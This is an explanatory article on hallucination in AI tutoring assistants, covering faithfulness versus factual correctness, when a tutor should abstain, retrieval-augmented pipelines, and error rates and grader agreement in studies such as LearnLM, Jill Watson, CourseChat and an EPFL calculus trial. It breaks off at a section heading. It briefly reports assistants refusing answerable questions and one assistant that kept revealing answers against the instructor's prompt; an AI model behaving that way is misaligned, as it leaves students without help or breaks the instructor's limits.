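# Hallucination in AI tutoring assistants: grounding answers, filtering wrong ones, and testing when a tutor should not answer

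## What counts as a wrong answer from a tutoring assistant?

A tutoring assistant is a chatbot, built on a large language model, that answers students' questions or guides their work in a course. The instructor supplies course material such as the syllabus, slides, notes and perhaps a textbook. Students ask when an assignment is due, what a term means or why their code crashes, often late in the evening when no staff are around. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK and found that 95% used AI in some way and 61% had used an AI assistant to explain concepts while preparing assessed work. Those figures include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, but instructors are also building tools for their own courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues,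 2026) reports course-navigation tools in 25 classes, coaching agents in 19 and practice tutors in 18.

A large language model is a statistical model trained on an enormous body of text. It answers a question by producing, a fragment at a time, text that would plausibly come next. Later training makes the answers more helpful and accurate, but a made-up date is still as grammatical as the right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A fluent statement that is false, or that is not supported by the material the model was meant to rely on, is usually called a hallucination.

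An assistant's wording rarely shows that it is guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 142 factual questions, each in a clear and a vague version. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". These errors are hard for students to catch because they don't yet know the subject.

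### True, supported, or better left unanswered

That definition of hallucination covers both wrong answers, which are false whatever the course material contains, and unsupported claims, which the supplied passages do not back, whether or not they are true. Researchers tend to use "factuality" for truth about the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with a source, but usage has been inconsistent for years. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some earlier work took the source text itself as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing.

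*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction precisely. It divides an answer into separate claims and uses R for the reference text.

- Under the faithfulness criterion, the answer counts as a hallucination if it contains any claim that R does not back.
- Under the factual-correctness criterion, it counts only if some claim contradicts R, or if some specific, checkable claim (a date, a name, a number) is untrue.

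Under both criteria, a plain correct answer passes, while an answer that contradicts the reference fails, as does a correct answer with a false detail added. The criteria give different results for a correct answer that adds a true detail the reference doesn't mention.

Grading answers for support and grading them for truth give very different results in practice. Valjakka and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade 300 answers from another model and compared its verdicts with a human's. When prompted to check for support, GPT-5.4 rejected 110 answers that the human had accepted as correct, compared with 20 when prompted to check for truth. The human was grading for truth, so the 110 rejections are errors only by that standard. Valjakka and colleagues accept that support is often the right standard for assistants that answer from documents.

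However, checking an answer against its source is reliable only if the source is correct. In *FaithBench* (2024), if the passage states that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" counts as a hallucination. Real teaching material also contains errors. *Failing Grade* (Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues, 2019) examined 30 introductory psychology textbooks and found that 89% of those that define or explain statistical significance do so incorrectly. One fallacy it lists is that a significant result gives the alternative hypothesis a better than 95% chance of being true. If a slide included that claim, an assistant that repeated it with a citation would be faithful but wrong, while one that corrected it would fail the faithfulness criterion. The correction would also fail the factual-correctness criterion as Valjakka and colleagues wrote it, because they count contradicting the reference as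 an error, a rule better suited to an answer key than to a slide deck.

Even a true, well-supported answer can count as wrong if the assistant should not have answered at all. The material may lack the information, the question may be so vague that the assistant should ask for clarification, or the student may be supposed to work out the answer. *WIP* (2025), a work-in-progress paper on a tutor for circuit analysis, explicitly instructs its models not to disclose reference solutions. Such instructions don't always work. One instructor in the trial by Li and colleagues changed the prompt several times and found that the assistant "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

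### Four questions in a statistics course

Suppose four students write to the assistant for an introductory statistics course. How it should respond depends on the course material and the instructor's policy. A strict policy allows answers only from the course material. A permissive policy also allows the model's general knowledge, as long as the student can tell it apart from the course material.

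| Student's question | In the course material? | Strict policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is problem set 2 due? | Yes: the syllabus gives Friday 9 October, 5 p.m. | Give the date and cite the syllabus | The same |
| What is the sample variance? | Yes: lecture 3 defines it, dividing by n − 1 | Give the lecture's definition and cite it | Give the lecture's definition; add an outside example if it helps, with a label |
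| Can we bring a formula sheet to the exam? | No | State that the material does not cover this; send the student to the instructor | The same |
| What is bootstrapping? | No | State that the material does not cover this | Explain it, with a note that it comes from outside the course |

The formula sheet question needs particular care because a model trained on thousands of syllabuses can easily answer "one sheet, both sides", which is the rule in some courses. But only the instructor can set the rule for this exam, so a permissive policy doesn't give the assistant any more information about it. Bootstrapping means drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the existing data to estimate how much a result would vary from sample to sample. Unlike the exam rule, this is something a capable model can explain well, so a refusal would deprive the student of a useful answer. However, no passage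 exists to check the explanation against.

The variance question has more than one accepted answer, because some books divide by n instead of n − 1. An assistant that follows one of those books would give a legitimate definition, but a student whose course uses n − 1 would lose marks.

Working systems take both approaches. *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (Brisson, Segarra and Smits, 2026) describes a strict assistant for a database design course. It first identifies the type of passage a question requires, such as a definition or a comparison. If the course has no such passage, it returns a fixed message that restates its scope and invites the student to rephrase, without searching more widely. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes CourseChat, a less strict business-school tutor. When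 the selected module has nothing relevant, it can draw on other material from the same course and on the conversation so far, and it notifies the student that it has done so. If it still finds no evidence, it reports the gap.

### Four outcomes

A question is answerable if the course material contains enough information to answer it, and unanswerable otherwise, even if the answer is common knowledge. Declining to answer is called abstention. A tutoring assistant can answer or abstain on either kind of question.

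| | Assistant answers | Assistant declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable** | Correct answer, or a wrong one | Unnecessary refusal |
| **Unanswerable** | Answer without support from the material, true or false | Appropriate abstention |

The top left cell needs its two halves because an assistant can have the right document and still give a wrong answer. *Jill Watson* (Taneja, Maiti and colleagues, 2024) describes Georgia Tech's assistant of that name and reprints some real exchanges. In one, from an AI course, the assistant expanded the abbreviation RPM as "Resource Planning and Management". In that course it stands for Raven's Progressive Matrices, a type of reasoning test, and the assistant gave the right expansion only after the student objected. In another exchange, which belongs in the bottom right cell, a student asked for the grading rubric for a homework. The assistant's documents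 did not include it, and the assistant referred the student to the course website or the instructor.

The bottom left cell includes both acceptable answers and failures. The bootstrapping explanation is acceptable under a permissive policy, because it is what the instructor wanted. An invented rule about formula sheets falls in the same cell but is a failure.

Shapiro and Lindemann ran a trial version of CourseChat, with a larger model and automatic checks on its drafts, on 12 fixed cases. Nine drafts passed the checks, including one with a materially wrong claim. The checks withheld the other three. Two of those cases lacked evidence, and the third was a follow-up question that the system could have answered. Twelve cases are too few to establish a rate, but they include a wrong answer that passed the checks and an unnecessary refusal, which a single accuracy figure would not distinguish.

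Some scoring schemes do not penalise refusals. *HalluScore* (2026), a test of hallucination in question answering, counts "I don't know" as no hallucination. That is reasonable for measuring hallucination, but an assistant that refused every question would get a perfect score. Tests therefore need to report coverage, the share of questions that the assistant attempts, alongside the error rate among those attempts. On the vague questions from Sadi and colleagues, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?", the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time, and coverage fell from 98.3% to 66.3%. Wrong answers fell slightly as a share of all questions, from 38.5% to 34.5%, but rose from 39.1% to 52.0% of the questions the models attempted. Sadi and colleagues recommend scoring a request for clarification as a separate outcome, since a student who gets one can reply.

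### From question to answer

Most assistants process a question in roughly the same stages. Suppose the statistics student has been discussing problem set 2 and now types "When is it due?"

1. *Interpret.* A search for "it" will find nothing useful, so the assistant first rewrites the question as "When is problem set 2 due?" The system in *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) uses the rewritten version only for searching and keeps the student's own words for the reply. Asking the student what "it" means is a safeguard that belongs here. So is sorting out questions that have nothing to do with the course, although Taneja and colleagues warn that their sorter may reject relevant ones.

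2. *Retrieve.* Search software picks out passages, short stretches of course material that it stores and fetches as units. Giving these to the model to answer from is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Jill Watson ranks the passages, keeps the best 20 and offers them to the model five at a time until one batch yields an answer. CourseChat adds a minimum relevance score, which students can raise but not lower.

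3. *Draft.* The model writes an answer under instructions. Jill Watson's are typical: use only these passages, cite the document and page, and admit it when the passages don't contain the answer. The prompt also includes the current date, without which "due this week" means nothing. For a calculation, the designer can have the model solve the problem several times and compare the results, or pass the arithmetic to a separate program.

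4. *Check.* A support check tests whether the passages back the draft. Jill Watson's version looks for entailment, the relation between two texts when the second must be true if the first is. It asks a language model whether the five passages imply the answer.

5. *Show or withhold.* A draft that fails the check need not disappear. Jill Watson shows it under a warning that confidence is low, while the trial version of CourseChat replaced it with a fixed message about the gap in the evidence. Staff can also review answers at this point, before students see them, at the cost of a wait.

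No safeguard covers every step from search to answer. If the search fetches last year's syllabus, the draft can repeat last year's deadline and still pass the support check. The checks in the CourseChat trial confirmed that each quotation came from the source, but an answer can quote a source accurately and still misinterpret it. In the same trial, the larger model presented a qualified benefit of holding cash as a guarantee.

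A better model won't necessarily prevent poor answers. Shapiro and Lindemann point out that a poor reply to a follow-up question can come from lost context, a missing passage, a filter that rejected a useful passage, or a model that misstated good evidence. In one of their courses, CourseChat at first kept to the intended topic in 31 of 60 follow-up questions. After they changed how it interprets follow-ups, without changing the language model, it did so in all 60. These counts don't measure whether the answers were correct.

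### What students ask for

The balance of risks also depends on the type of request. In an introductory Python course, *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) counted 61 requests to explain a concept, 38 about how to do something and 34 about understanding code or fixing errors in it. *How Do I ...?* (2026) found that procedural questions were the most common, and that they made up a larger share in a chatbot for assessed work than in one for practice.

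Questions about logistics have short answers that exist only within the course. The model's general knowledge is useless for them and sometimes harmful, as with the formula sheet, and a correct answer about a deadline becomes wrong as soon as the instructor moves it. But these answers are the easiest to verify. Jill Watson's sample answer about a project deadline cites page 13 of the syllabus, where a student can check it.

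For questions about concepts, by contrast, much of what a model learned in training is relevant, so its answer is more likely to be roughly right, but its errors are harder to see. It may use a definition from another textbook, leave out a condition, or state a qualified claim without its qualification. Checking whether the lecture supports the answer can catch some of these errors, if the lecture itself is correct.

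Course material usually can't supply everything a worked problem needs. The slides give the formula for a confidence interval but not the interval for the numbers in the exercise, so a solution can follow the lecture's method and still contain an arithmetic error. The assistant may also have been supposed to withhold the solution.

Feedback on a student's own work is wrong if it approves a mistake or "corrects" a step that was fine. One student in *How Do I ...?* asked whether an equation was right: "so fbody/ rho = rho g?" The answer isn't in any lecture, so the assistant has to read what the student wrote, compare it with a correct solution and find where they differ. The circuit-analysis tutor adds the student's submitted solution to the prompt for this reason. An assistant that has only the lecture notes can explain the topic faithfully and still miss the student's error.

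## How often do people who check the answers find them wrong?

In May and June 2025, an AI maths tutor drafted messages for pupils at five UK secondary schools, and teachers read each draft before any pupil saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi, reports that the teachers sent 74.4% of the drafts unchanged. An audit after the trial found factual errors in five of the 3,617 drafts. Both figures depend heavily on what the drafts needed to cover and on which drafts the auditors reread.

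### The LearnLM classroom trial

The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, used Eedi in class for an hour a week. Its questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. When pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, they received one of two kinds of help, depending on a random assignment. Ninety-one pupils received a written hint about the misconception, and the other 74 entered a chat with one of 17 tutors, all qualified teachers. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether the tutor wrote the messages or supervised LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash trained for teaching. The pupil's screen looked the same either way. Supervising tutors could approve, edit or replace each draft, and were told to keep revising until they would be satisfied sending it themselves.

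LearnLM had an easier job than most tutoring assistants. Its prompt contained the question, the pupil's wrong answer, the probable misconception and an explanation of the correct answer, so it rarely had to work out a solution. Its instructions were to keep messages short, ask one question at a time and not give the answer away. One draft, without its emojis, was "Nearly! –8 – 4 is?", which makes almost no claims that could be false.

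Tutors changed 926 drafts. Some changes were tiny, usually a deleted emoji, and counting those drafts as accepted raises the approval rate to 76.4%. The most common reason for an edit (44.3%) was pacing: LearnLM's drafts kept adding questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of edits adjusted the tone. "Factual or contextual clarity" accounted for 33.6%, or about 310 drafts, far more than the five errors. In one of these clarity edits, the tutor replaced a question about what subtracting 0 from 20 meant on a graph with one about how many students were in the class. The tutor's question was easier to follow, but the draft wasn't false.

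Of the five errors, one was mathematical (a wrong highest common factor for 6 and 9) and one was a stray word in Chinese characters. The other three misstated details of the conversation. In one of these, LearnLM told a pupil that they had chosen "Certain" when they had chosen "Impossible".

The auditors looked for errors only among the drafts that tutors had changed. They would have missed any false statement that a tutor approved, so five is a minimum. If 1% of the 2,691 approved drafts contained an error, there would be about 27 more.

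The learning results were good. These are the estimated success rates after each kind of help:

| | Written hint | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point advantage over tutors alone in the last row has a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so there may be no real difference. A teacher read LearnLM's drafts for every pupil who worked with it, so the trial can't show what would have happened if LearnLM had sent its messages directly.

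### What a hurried reviewer would miss

Nobody planted known errors among the drafts, so the share that tutors would have caught is unknown. Google and Eedi estimated the speed of supervised tutoring in a simulation after the trial, in which six tutors handled chats while six others played pupils and opened a new session every minute. Tutors who wrote their own messages sustained 2.3 chats at once on average, and those with LearnLM's drafts sustained 3.5. Each chat took longer with LearnLM (5.1 minutes, up from 3.9), but the estimated output rose from 35 to 41 chats an hour. The cost per chat fell from about £1.00 to £0.86.

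A typical supervised chat in the trial had about eight turns. At 41 chats an hour, the tutor had roughly eleven seconds per turn to read the pupil's message, read the draft and decide. A tutor can notice Chinese characters in that time, but to catch "Certain" in place of "Impossible", they have to look back at what the pupil chose, and people probably skip that check when two or three other chats are waiting.

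A full explanation takes much longer to check. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, in which an experienced calculus instructor rated 40 answers from each of several models. This took about 3.5 hours per model, or about five minutes an answer. Instructors in the study said the errors were typically subtle and that students working alone might not detect them. A reviewer who skims is likely to miss them too.

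Review also depends on what the reviewer knows. *Oversight in Action* (Qiao, Denny and Giacaman, 2024) describes a software engineering instructor at the University of Auckland who edited and posted AI drafts on a course forum. When a student asked something the instructor couldn't answer, the instructor sometimes used the AI's explanation instead of searching online. Unless the instructor then looks up the answer, they can only judge whether the draft sounds right.

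### Longer answers and larger error rates

The EPFL team chose a small open model that it had trained further on past exchanges between students and staff. Five calculus instructors then graded the model's answers to 150 questions from the course forum. They judged 75.3% of the answers fully correct and 12% mostly correct, which leaves about 19 incorrect answers. They also compared each answer with the course instructor's original answer, and preferred the instructor's in 64% of cases. The model tended to write a long explanation even when the student wanted a hint or a quick confirmation.

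An older system did much better on easier material. In *From Passive Watching to Active Learning*, Bodonhelyi, Thaqi and colleagues (2025) tested SAM, a chat assistant built on GPT-4o that answers questions while a student watches a lecture video. In the main study, 42 people used it during a 28-minute introduction to neural networks. Two machine learning experts checked its answers and judged 242 correct and six incorrect, an accuracy of 97.6%.

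Most of the answers the experts flagged were not outright false. For example, SAM gave a general explanation of matrix indices to someone asking about the indices in a network's weight matrix. In another case it replied "Please focus on the lecture material" instead of answering. No participant pointed out an error in the chat. In the survey afterwards, 23 of the 42 said SAM had never given them an incorrect answer and 15 said they hadn't noticed. Bodonhelyi and colleagues acknowledge that such reports may be unreliable, which is why they brought in the experts.

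Staff also make mistakes and leave things out, so an assistant's error rate is more informative when compared with theirs. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) compares answers from educators and language models, using 170 real questions from a first Python course. Educators had answered 134 of them at the time. One expert wrote a reference answer to all 170. An LLM judge, which is a language model used to grade answers, then scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how well it covered the teaching points in the reference. The educators averaged 2.925 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.335.

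Under the judge's scoring guide, an answer must score at least 3 to be fit to show to a student. Gemini 3 Flash, set to minimal reasoning, met that threshold on 82.35% of questions. The educators met it on 64.93% of the questions they answered.

That puts 30 of the model's 170 answers below the threshold, but those 30 were not necessarily false. An answer can score 2 because it is too long or leaves out two key points. The scoring can also penalise useful advice. In one example, a student's program converted angles to radians but never stored the results. An AI answer explained this and added that the program should round the final distance instead of truncating it. Both the judge and a human expert took off a point for the extra remark, although the exercise required rounding and the student's code truncated the distance.

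The educators' low average also needs careful interpretation. They were answering during a busy semester, and a short pointer may be all a student needs even if it covers only part of a reference answer. The researchers had also refined the AI's prompt on the same set of questions, an advantage the educators did not have. The study is decent evidence that a current model's drafts are more complete than hurried staff replies, but much weaker evidence about which contain more false statements. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) likewise found that AI feedback was at least as good as the average teaching assistant's, and that feedback from teaching assistants varied much more in quality.

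### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| System | One item | What counts as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM, school maths | A message of a line or two | A factual error, in a draft that a tutor had changed | 5 of 3,617 |
| SAM, neural networks lecture | An answer to a viewer's question | A false or off-context answer | 6 of 248 |
| EPFL model, calculus | A full explanation | An answer that instructors graded incorrect | About 19 of 150 |
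| Gemini 3 Flash, programming | An answer about the student's code | A coverage score below 3 | 30 of 170 |

The rates in this table don't show that LearnLM is more accurate than the other assistants, because the size of the item being checked can alone change a rate several times over. Suppose each of an assistant's messages independently has a 1% chance of containing an error. About 8% of its eight-message chats will then contain at least one, so the same assistant is 99% accurate if researchers count messages and 92% accurate if they count chats. Some studies count all the help given on a problem as one item, so a single wrong step makes the whole item wrong. The 32% error rate from early research on ChatGPT's mathematics hints was counted this way.

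The questions differ just as much. SAM's users mostly asked about standard topics such as weights and activation functions, which appear many times in any large model's training data. The EPFL set included hard questions that went beyond the supplied lecture notes. LearnLM already had the solution. Some samples are also tiny, such as the 12 cases in the CourseChat audit. The models range from one small enough for a university to run itself to large commercial ones, all of which newer models have since surpassed.

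A comparison is more useful when the questions and graders stay the same and only the assistant changes. Van Mullem and colleagues did this with their 170 questions. Gemma-27B, a 2024 model that a university can run on its own computers, averaged 1.82, well below the educators. Most of the newer models scored higher than the educators.

### How far the graders agree

All of these rates also depend on who graded the answers. The EPFL instructors agreed on correctness 92% of the time but on relevance only 62% of the time, partly because some regarded extra detail as helpful and others as clutter. Graders agreed less often about facts in *EduMod-LLM*, a study of an assistant for a large data science course at the University of California, Berkeley. Mittal, Khare and colleagues (2025) asked two experienced teaching assistants to grade the same 20 answers, discuss their differences and grade again.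 After the discussion, they gave the same factuality score to 85% of the answers, the same relevance score to 80% and the same style score to 75%.

High agreement can also mean little when nearly every answer is correct. SAM's two experts agreed on 96.0% of answers before they discussed them. Two people who each marked a random 2.4% of answers as wrong would agree about 95% of the time, so the 96.0% figure doesn't show whether the experts flagged the same few answers.

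To check an LLM judge, researchers have people and the judge grade the same sample of answers. If the scores are close enough, the judge grades the rest. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, the two teaching assistants labelled 180 of the 1,000 student questions. Of the models tried as judges, DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the human scores, matching them exactly in nearly 90% of cases for factuality and more than 70% for relevance and style. The researchers then used it to compare assistants on all 1,000 questions, and GPT-4.1 came first with an average of 4.65 out of 5 for factuality.

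The judge matched the human score nearly 90% of the time, while the teaching assistants matched each other only 85% of the time on their 20 answers. But the averages are so close to 5 that a generous judge would often match the human score without checking much. This judge's prompt described it as "a kind grader" and instructed it to choose the higher score when in doubt.

The important measure for a safeguard is the share of wrong answers the judge catches, and the EPFL study allows a rough estimate. Barghorn and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini grade the same 150 answers as the instructors. It marked six answers (4%) fully correct that the instructors had marked incorrect. The instructors had found only about 19 incorrect answers, so the judge gave full marks to nearly a third of them. It also marked 6.7% of answers incorrect that the instructors considered fully correct.

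The judge in the programming study matched an expert's score exactly on 55% of 100 test answers and came within one point on 91.66%. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.655. That is respectable for a six-point scale, but a one-point difference can move an answer from "fit to show" to "not fit".

The test itself has bigger problems. The researchers refined the judge's prompt on those same 100 answers, so agreement would probably be lower on new ones. Language models wrote all 100, so nobody checked how the judge treats answers written by people, even though the study's main comparison is between models and people. The judge also receives only the two answers, without the student's question, so it cannot detect when the reference answer is based on a misunderstanding of the question.

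LLM judges are even worse at assessing whether an answer suits the student. Averaged over correctness, relevance and completeness, o4-mini agreed with the EPFL instructors in 55.3% of cases, with most of the disagreement over relevance and completeness. LLM judges also have difficulty with proofs. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found substantial disagreement between a model and teaching assistants who graded the same proofs. When Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade whether answers were supported instead of whether they were true, they found that the instructions can matter as much as the model.

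The Berkeley and programming judges both need a reference answer. They can help a university choose between assistants before the course begins, but they can't check the answer to a student's new question, because nobody has written a reference for it.

### Staff review on course forums

A course forum gives staff more time than a live chat does. In the Auckland course, the instructor typed commands into the forum's ordinary comment box, and students couldn't see them. One command searched the course material and the previous year's discussions and listed the five closest matches from each. Another had GPT-4 draft a reply, and the instructor could attach any of those matches and add instructions, such as to explain a step for someone new to the topic. The draft stayed private until the instructor edited and published it.

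Over six weeks, the instructor used the system to answer 95 of 253 posts. More than half of the drafts needed fewer than ten edits, and most edits were deletions. Once, GPT-4 supplied a block of code when the student only wanted a detail of the assignment clarified, and the instructor cut the code. About three-quarters of the drafting commands used an option that made the reply look as if it came from an anonymous classmate. Students knew that the forum had an AI module but not which posts came from it, so they had no particular reason to be more sceptical of those replies.

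At Berkeley, students chose whether to allow an AI draft. A teaching assistant screened the question, removing personal information, then requested a draft that only staff could see. The teaching assistant could post the draft unchanged, or edit or rewrite it first. Mittal and colleagues illustrate the edits with invented examples. In one, the draft gives the range of a Spearman correlation as 0 to 1, and the teaching assistant corrects it to −1 to 1.

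The instructor in Qiao and colleagues' study reported saving time on questions whose answer was somewhere in an assignment handout, because the system found the passage faster than the instructor could remember where it was. The study did not measure how many minutes the drafts saved. When a reply needed very specific context, choosing the right material was cumbersome, and it was sometimes quicker to type a one-line answer by hand. The EPFL instructor likewise found that correcting a draft often took more effort than adding a comment or writing a new answer, and edited only 1.4% of the drafts.

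Careful review takes a lot of time even when the drafts are good. The EPFL forum received 569 questions between the start of the semester and 25 November. The instructor needed five minutes per answer in the earlier grading exercise, so checking all the answers at that rate would take nearly 50 hours. Staff may also not keep up that effort. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), teaching assistants could use AI drafts when they wrote feedback on coursework. Over time, the share of feedback that drew on a draft fell from 59.75% to 33.78%, and the teaching assistants rated the drafts as less useful.

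The other drawback is delay. EPFL avoided it by posting the model's answer almost at once, labelled as the model's, and having the instructor review it within about 24 hours. Students posted most around deadlines and at weekends, when staff are hardest to reach. Of the 105 students who answered a survey about the forum, 69.5% agreed that immediate answers saved them time. But the instructor later deleted 44.7% of the model's answers, mostly for reasons other than factual errors, such as being too complicated or answering a different question from the one the student meant. A student could have been working from one of these answers for most of a day before it was deleted, and 39% of those surveyed trusted the answers enough to use them without always checking.

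Qiao and colleagues argue that some delay is acceptable on a forum, where students already expect to wait, and that instant help can tempt them to ask before they have thought about the problem. Their study did not test this argument, which is plausible for a question about how interfaces work but less convincing for a student who can't get a program to run on the night it is due. Human help can also be fast. The student with the unconverted angles posted at 23:38, and an educator had found the problem by 23:41.

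## Does answering from course material reduce errors?

Staff can't review every answer before a student needs it, so most designers also try to prevent errors by giving the model course material to answer from. This helps most with facts that exist only within the course, such as deadlines and formatting rules. The benefit is smaller and less certain for general concepts, which a capable model can already explain. Retrieval can also introduce errors, because the search may return the wrong passage.

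### How retrieval works

Kahl, Löffler and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Advanced LLM Techniques on AI-Lecture Tutors*, divide retrieval into indexing, which happens before any student asks a question, and querying. To index a robotics course at the University of Münster, they extracted the slide text from eleven 90-minute lectures, had GPT-4 describe the figures, transcribed the recordings and matched the speech to the slides.

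Software then cuts the text into passages. Very short passages can separate a formula from the explanation of when to use it, while long ones mix several topics. Neighbouring passages often overlap, so a sentence on the boundary appears whole in at least one. Wright (2026), in *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes*, used passages of 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) with an overlap of 100. Beacon, the assistant in *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support*, stores details such as the document title and slide number with each passage so an answer can cite them.

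Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions, even if they share few words. When a student asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector, and the software ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The dot product q · p multiplies each number in q by the matching number in p and adds up the results. The length ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of q's numbers. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

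In practice, these vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but suppose they had three. The question "What is the sample variance?" becomes (3, 4, 0), the lecture 3 passage that defines the variance is (4, 3, 0), and the syllabus passage on late work is (0, 3, 4). All three vectors have length 5.

- Lecture 3: (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- Late work: (3×0 + 4×3 + 0×4) / (5×5) = 12/25 = 0.48

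The lecture passage ranks first. The score measures only how close the subjects are, so a slide with a wrong definition of variance could score just as high. Shapiro and Lindemann show students a relevance score in CourseChat and stress that it is not the probability that the explanation is correct.

Beacon passes the seven highest-scoring passages to the model, even if their scores are low. Other systems also limit the search to one course or module. CourseChat keeps a separate collection for each offering of a course, so two sections with different instructors don't share documents. It also ranks original lectures and readings above generated study aids.

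Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question and a passage together and scores how well they match. It can pick up details that are lost when the question and passage are converted into separate vectors, but it is too slow to run on thousands of passages, so it usually reorders a shortlist from the first search.

Finally, the software combines the question, the chosen passages and instructions into a prompt. Kahl and colleagues used instructions similar to Jill Watson's, with slide numbers as citations.

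### The same model with and without the material

The most direct test is to give a model the same questions with and without retrieval. *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (Shen, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Hicke and colleagues did this with forum questions from an introductory programming course. Retrieval raised GPT-4's accuracy score from 0.40 to 0.73. This rise probably overstates the reduction in errors, because the score covered both factual correctness and groundedness, which is how closely an answer follows the supplied text. A model that never received the text can score badly on groundedness even when its answer is true.

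Castleman and Turkcan, in *Examining the Influence of Varied Levels of Domain Knowledge Base Inclusion* (2024), scored accuracy alone and found a smaller gain. They had three versions of a GPT-4 tutor assess students' answers to questions about the history of AI. The version given only the subject of the lesson was right 67% of the time. Adding a few sentences describing the topic raised this to 77%. With the relevant parts of the lecture transcript added as well, accuracy was 74%. Two human experts scored about 87%.

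Only four students took part, with nine questions each, so the drop from 77% to 74% is about one answer. Even the seven-point gain over the version with no material is only two or three answers. The study gives little reason to think that the transcript helped more than the short description.

Kahl and colleagues also concluded that retrieval, combined with a detailed prompt, gave more factual answers in the robotics course. But they relied mainly on automatic scores of how closely an answer matched a reference in wording or meaning, and most of those scores favoured shorter answers.

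Another approach is to change the facts in the course material so that the model's own knowledge gives the wrong answer. Jain, Cui and Chen (2025), in *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, used an existing set of five school textbooks with deliberately altered facts, for example that night-vision goggles detect ultraviolet light instead of infrared. The 3,005 multiple-choice questions had the altered fact as the correct answer and the real one among the wrong options, so a model that answered from memory would tend to fail. Jain and colleagues also told the model, GPT-4.1 mini, to trust the textbook over its training.

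The researchers varied how much text the software had to search. Every retrieval method scored well when given only the right passage or the 9,500 words around it. The choice of method mattered more with whole textbooks. Ordinary vector search kept up in chemistry and physics, where the books had fewer than 80,000 words. In biology, history and geography, where the books had 146,000 to 258,000 words, it fell behind a method that first builds a graph of the people, places and concepts in the text and the links between them.

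These results suggest that a model will usually follow the course's version once it has the right passage, at least when firmly instructed to, and that finding the passage is the harder part. This helps a student whose course divides by n − 1, but it also means that an assistant is likely to repeat a mistake on a slide.

The graph method is slow. In another experiment by the same researchers, building the graph for an average textbook took about 35 minutes and 4,000 calls to a language model. Answers then took at least 36 seconds on average, compared with about five for vector search. Few students would wait that long to look up a definition, although the delay might be acceptable for an essay question about a whole book.

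### A short course with little to retrieve

Many courses have far less text than a textbook. In *Improving AI assistants embedded in short e-learning courses with limited textual content*, Marciniak, Kubis and colleagues (2025) worked with a three-to-four-hour introduction to machine learning at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań. They added Wikipedia articles defining the course's key concepts to the collection that the assistant searched, because they didn't want to lengthen the course just to help the assistant.

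Fourteen students who had finished the course wrote 94 questions, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered them. Two instructors and a student, who could see a reference answer and the retrieved passages, then judged whether each answer was adequate.

| What the assistant used | Adequate | Not adequate | Don't know | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course text | 47% | 41% | 12% | 0.14 |
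| Course text and definitions | 53% | 38% | 9% | 0.26 |
| Course text, definitions and reranking | 55% | 31% | 14% | 0.24 |

The definitions raised the share of adequate answers by six points, which is five or six questions out of 94. But the three graders agreed little. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was only 0.14 to 0.26, not far above the 0 expected by chance. With agreement this low, three different graders could plausibly have found no gain.

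The two-point gain from reranking is even less convincing. Reranking slightly improved the first passage in the list, but the share of relevant passages found in the top five fell from 32% to 22%. The share of answers judged inadequate changed more, falling from 38% to 31%, but most of that drop was matched by a rise in "don't know" responses.

The graders also judged more than whether an answer was true. One student asked whether class imbalance matters, meaning that one category in a data set is much rarer than another. The assistant correctly said it does, and gave the example of a disease that affects one person in a hundred, where a model that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate. This answer ended up as a "don't know". Marciniak and colleagues describe it as generally correct but long, dense and poorly connected to the course's definitions.

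All three versions used retrieval, so the study can't show whether retrieval is better than no retrieval. It does suggest that adding the right documents, which an instructor can do without programming, may help more than adjusting the search.

### When people prefer a looser answer

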